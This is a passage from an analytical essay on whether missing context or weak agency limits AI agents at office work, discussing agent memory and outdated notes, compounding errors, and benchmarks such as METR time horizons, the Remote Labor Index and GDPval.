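Fable 5 is a much newer and better model, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of its lead came from better notes. Sonnet 3.7's trouble with filing is more informative because it shows that notes can become a burden when the writer cannot tell what will matter later.

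An agent has to make that judgement in the middle of a task. To address this, Anthropic launched an offline review called "dreaming" for its agents in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Between tasks, a model compares the notes with the records of past sessions, then corrects errors, merges duplicates and reorganises the rest. This is arguably the sort of early version that Patel predicted for 2026.

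In the game, Claude had noted that a building near a mountain pass was east of the mountain, when it was to the west. It therefore believed it had already crossed, and three times it dropped off a ledge that led back the way it had come. It wrote that it should stop, and never reached the next city. When the researchers ran the review on the same notes, it caught the mistake by checking the session records, and Claude got through with the corrected note. This is a single case that Anthropic chose to publish, but it shows why an agent should keep the original records, since the notes alone gave Claude no reason to doubt itself.

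In a larger test, Anthropic used about 350,000 files from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. The files came to roughly 420 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 420 times. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents explored the files and built a wiki, a set of linked pages of their findings. The researchers then asked 25 questions and measured the share of marking criteria that the answers met. Answers based on the wiki alone met 13% of the criteria after two sessions of building and 48% after all 128. Answers based on search alone met 53%, and those based on both search and the full wiki met 61%.

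机器之心 compares the early wiki to a new employee's knowledge and the later one to an experienced employee's, a comparison Aschenbrenner might have made himself. The gain over search is useful but modest, and 25 questions are too few to measure it precisely. The combination also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If those were input tokens, they would cost 16 cents at Fable 5.2's price, so a company would need to ask many questions before the savings covered the cost of the 128 sessions spent building the wiki.

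The wiki helped most when an answer was spread over several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, most of which required several files, agents with a wiki scored 87%, compared with 73% for agents with search. On another legal task, where single files usually held the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case, the agents turned ten documents into a 68-page wiki nearly twice as long as the originals.

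Storing the raw records and letting agents search them seems to help less. In *Agentics*, the pseudonymous engineer theahura (2026) found no benefit on software tasks from letting agents search their past sessions, provided they had other sources of context. His company had built a product on the belief that this search would help, so he had an incentive to find a benefit.

### When the facts change

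Finding the right memory does not guarantee that an agent will use it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 difficult cases in which the software had given the agent the correct, up-to-date fact. The agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

Outdated notes are a worse problem because the agent may follow them, and this problem is relatively neglected. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a survey of 435 papers that found researchers focus more on storing and retrieving memories than on correcting or discarding them.

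Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested what happens when a lesson stops being true. In their simulation, an agent learned which tool worked for each kind of task, and then the researchers changed which tool worked without announcing it. After the change, an agent with append-only memory, which keeps even outdated notes, succeeded on 21% of tasks, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. When the agents ran real tools on real files, the rates were 20% with append-only memory and 30% without memory.

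According to the paper, an agent would do better without memory when ξη > b, where ξ is the chance that it retrieves an outdated note, η is the chance that it then follows the note, and b is the improvement in its success rate from notes that are still correct. If the agent retrieves an outdated note 60% of the time and follows it half of those times, its success rate falls by 30 percentage points, so the correct notes have to raise the rate by more than that for memory to help.

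The researchers' own system, TEPA, succeeded on 95% of tasks after the change. It counts how often later experience has supported a note (s) and contradicted it (f), and estimates the note's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). After at least five observations, it retires any note whose estimate is below 0.3. For example, a note with one success and four failures scores 2/7, or about 0.29, so TEPA retires it. A run of recent failures can also retire a note sooner. TEPA keeps retired notes in an archive that the agent doesn't see in ordinary use.

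These simulations used simple fixed programs in place of a language model. A real model might notice that an old note looked doubtful, so the 21% does not predict results in an office. Zhou and colleagues also tested a real model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on updated facts. It answered 58% of questions correctly when the memory kept every version of a fact and 89% with TEPA. Simply overwriting the old fact with the new one also scored 89%, so an elaborate system may be unnecessary when somebody states the change outright.

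But overwriting memories destroys the history. In *PACMI* (2026), a method that did this answered only 42% of questions about how things used to be. A company would need that history if a customer disputed last year's invoice.

Most of TEPA's remaining errors came in the first few tasks after a change, because it had to fail several times before it dropped the old note. In a company, those failures might be wrong quotes sent to customers. A human employee would often avoid them because a coworker had mentioned the new price list at lunch.

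## Whether missing context is the main obstacle

Documents, search and notes help only if a model can keep track of its work while using them. A programmer who used Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, doubted that models could. In a 2024 comment on the essay, the programmer wrote that context windows were already large and had helped less than expected, mostly by saving users the trouble of moving relevant code next to the cursor. A model with poor working memory loses track partway through a long answer, however much background it has read. If that is usually the problem, missing context is not a main reason why companies leave models out of office work, and GPT-4 would have done such work poorly even with all the relevant background.

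The same reader considered test-time compute the most essential of Aschenbrenner's three ingredients and also the weakest part of his argument. Aschenbrenner proposed that models think for far longer and stay on track, but the original problem was how to keep them on track.

Kannegieter objected that models are not accurate enough. Nobody would get into a self-driving car that was right 90% of the time, and a research agent that occasionally makes up a result, then builds on it, would soon be useless. Internet access or other tools would not help it judge which information to trust.

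Aschenbrenner conceded part of this in the essay. He wrote that long context mostly worked for text the model reads, but that when the model produces a long train of thought itself, after a while it "goes off the rails or gets stuck".

### Thinking for longer

Aschenbrenner's answer was to train models to use more test-time compute. He converts tokens into working time by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. A working week is then 240,000 tokens, and a million tokens is about a month. The conversion measures the amount of thinking but not its quality, so a model could use a million tokens repeating the same steps without doing a month's work.

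The model also needs some habits that people learn from long projects, such as making a plan, criticising a draft, trying another approach and going back when something looks wrong. Aschenbrenner noted that the internet has very little text that shows these habits, because hardly anyone publishes a complete record of their thoughts during a month of work. He expected developers to need a new kind of training, though perhaps only a small amount of reinforcement learning. In the interview with Patel, he contrasted this with a slower path to agents, in which developers keep building bigger models and each one makes fewer mistakes per step.

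Aschenbrenner also roughly estimated how much longer thinking would help. In the board game Hex, a program can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using about 16 times more compute during play. If a similar trade-off held for language models, thinking 10,000 times longer would improve them about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Hex is a favourable case because every game has a clear winner, while most office work has no equally clear measure of success.

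In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. This was at the early end of Aschenbrenner's range of six months to three years. The Copilot user then added a note to the comment, conceding that extra computation did seem to improve reasoning and that Aschenbrenner had apparently known more than he could say. In it, the user did not withdraw the complaint about long context windows.

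Context and agency are hard to separate. In the interview, Patel asked where a model would find the training data to work out, from a Slack conversation, what project a team was working on. This was a question about onboarding, and Aschenbrenner answered it by talking about test-time compute. His answer makes sense because onboarding is a long task. Someone who reads a month of messages has to work out which decisions still stand, who overruled whom, and what everyone has stopped mentioning. A model that cannot do long tasks will be bad at onboarding itself, even with every message in its context window.

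### How small errors add up

Suppose a job takes 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of finishing the job is p⁵⁰. With 95% reliability per step, an agent finishes about 8% of such jobs. With 99% it finishes about 61%, and with 99.9% about 95%. An agent can therefore do very well in a five-minute demonstration and still fail at nearly every long project. A briefing would help only with mistakes caused by missing information.

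Real steps are not independent, though, because an agent can notice a mistake and repair it. If the 95% agent repairs four out of five mistakes, only 1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and it finishes 61% of jobs instead of 8%. If it repairs 98% of them, it finishes 95%. Learning to correct errors can therefore help as much as a large improvement in the underlying model, which is why Aschenbrenner cared about it. Dependence between steps can also hurt the agent, as when Kannegieter's made-up result spoils every later step.

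Models got better at abandoning actions that don't work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted samples of failed runs by cause. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's, but o1's failures were on harder tasks.

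*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to time instead of steps, which gives an agent a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of 19-minute tasks. But Kwa and colleagues found that tasks had to be four to six times shorter for a model's success rate to rise from 50% to 80%, or 10 to 15 minutes long in this example. Agents therefore fail at short tasks more often than a constant rate of random errors would predict. Some short tasks probably contain an obstacle that the agent cannot get past, possibly missing information, which trying again does not supply.

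### Newcomers and maintainers

The best test of the new-hire comparison is a small side experiment in the same paper. Kwa and colleagues took five issues from one of METR's code repositories, splitting one in two to make six. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, then gave some of the issues to outside contractors, who were skilled programmers but had never worked on that code. AI agents attempted all six. A maintainer scored the results 1 if they were ready to use, 0.75 if they had trivial flaws, 0.25 if they needed small changes first and 0 if they needed a fundamental rewrite.

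| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that could not find a file | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| Reweight the data in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. For people, Aschenbrenner was right about how much a newcomer lacks, and if anything he understated it. The contractors were this much slower even with access to the whole repository, which makes it less likely that a company can onboard a model just by giving it the files. The maintainers' advantage came from having worked on the code, the kind of learning that Patel says models lack.

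Some of the gap is unrelated to the project. Contractors sometimes had to look up what a standard tool did or refresh their memory of a statistical method. The models already had this information, but had trouble working out how the parts of a real codebase fit together.

Contractors without context were slow but mostly finished the work, while the models tended either to do well or to fail completely. No model managed to add the comments in 30 attempts, although the job took a maintainer five minutes. Missing context made these issues harder for everyone, but the contractors were much better at making up for it as they worked. This suggests that weak agency was the main obstacle for the models of 2024, but the evidence is slight because there were only four timed comparisons.

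Kwa and colleagues picked one month of human work as a milestone partly because new hires begin to be useful after about that long. They suggest that an AI that could handle a month-long task might acquire context the way an employee does. If so, a sufficiently capable agent would onboard itself, and companies would not need a separate solution to the onboarding problem. The agent would still have to remember in later tasks what it had learned.

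### Tasks that come with a briefing

Another way to separate the causes is to supply the context and see what still goes wrong. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues did this in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) with 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Each agent received the brief and the input files, which the researchers had checked for completeness. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

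Missing company knowledge cannot explain much of the agents' failure, because the freelancers who had finished the same projects were outsiders too. In roughly 400 evaluations, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36%, corrupted or empty files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the agents being unable to check and fix their own work, the skill Aschenbrenner wanted to train.

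But childlike drawings and robotic voice-overs look like a lack of ability rather than of agency, which counts against Aschenbrenner's claim that the raw intelligence was mostly there. The index includes a lot of visual and audio work, which the agents of 2025 did poorly, so they probably scored lower on it than they would have on a sample of ordinary office tasks. The 2.5% figure is also more than a year old, so it doesn't show how well agents perform today.

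OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closer to office work and includes a direct test of context. Its 1,320 tasks come from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. With full instructions and reference files, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on 47.6% of tasks.

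The researchers then cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where in the files to find certain data, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context for itself. This is close to the before-and-after comparison that the essay lacked, and it supports the onboarding claim, because the same model did better work with a better briefing. However, GPT-5 still had the files and could have found some of the missing context there, so a more persistent agent's performance might have dropped less. The benchmark also excludes tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, in-house software or talking to colleagues, which take up most of a new hire's first month.

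Even with full context, the best model did worse than the expert on about half the tasks. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Some of these failures were easy to fix. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, the share of runs in which it looked at its own finished files rose from 15% to 97%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. GPT-5 could already inspect its files, so this gain is an example of unhobbling that required no onboarding.

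Unreliable work also costs money when most of it is good, because somebody has to check all of it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time an expert needs when trying a model once and redoing the task if the result is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's working time (under five minutes for GPT-5), R is the time to review its work (109 minutes), w is the chance that the work is good enough (39%), and H is the time the expert would need alone (404 minutes). The total is about 360 minutes, only slightly less than the expert would need alone. Raising w to 95% would cut the total to about 134 minutes, 109 of them spent on review. To be worth a colleague's salary, an agent must be reliable enough that its manager can stop checking everything, as managers eventually do with people.

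### Longer tasks in late 2026

Since then agents have become much better at long tasks. METR measures this by the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model succeeds at it half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes, which is consistent with Aschenbrenner's "few minutes". In early 2025 o3 reached 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks by November 2026, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

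Individual time-horizon estimates are rough. In March, Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older tests had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. But no plausible error could explain the rise from 4 minutes to 27 hours, so the 2024 objection that models cannot keep track of long work is now much weaker, at least for software. At the current rate, time horizons would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027, in time for Aschenbrenner's forecast.

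The 27-hour figure is much weaker evidence about context. METR designed its original tasks to need little background, and timed people who knew the field but not the particular project. If the new tasks are similar, 27 hours is the time a newcomer would take. An insider who worked 5 to 18 times faster would need 1.5 to 5.5 hours. That ratio comes from very short jobs and is probably smaller for long ones, where a newcomer has time to learn the project. Even so, it would be misleading to picture a model doing more than three days of an established employee's work.

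The tasks also have answers that METR can check. Models do worse where feedback is unclear or where they have to search for relevant information, although Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving about as fast on these messier tasks as on the others. In METR's latest tests, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's researchers know which evaluations they already have and what they still need, so a better briefing might have helped, but poor judgement by the models would also explain the result.

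In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Doubling the success rate in seven months is rapid progress in agency on real work.

OpenAI's agents still succeed much less often than METR's results would suggest. If a model's success rate still rises to 80% on tasks about a fifth as long as its time horizon, as it did in 2025, then a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete 80% of five-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of tasks shorter than that. Missing context could account for the whole difference. If OpenAI was estimating its own researchers' time, a three-hour task would take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours by the maintainers' ratio, and a model with a 27-hour horizon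 should then succeed about half the time. The match is partly luck, because the ratio comes from four small coding issues, the task times are OpenAI's own estimate, and METR and OpenAI may have used different models. Research tasks are also messier than test tasks, which would lower the score even for a well-briefed agent. Still, the onboarding explanation seems to fit the agents of late 2026 better than it fitted GPT-4, which would have lost track of the task with or without a briefing.

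OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Serving code presumably depends more on the rest of the company's systems, so a newcomer would struggle with it. But an agent watching a training run also gets quick, clear signs when something is wrong, so an agent that was merely bad at catching its own mistakes would show the same pattern.
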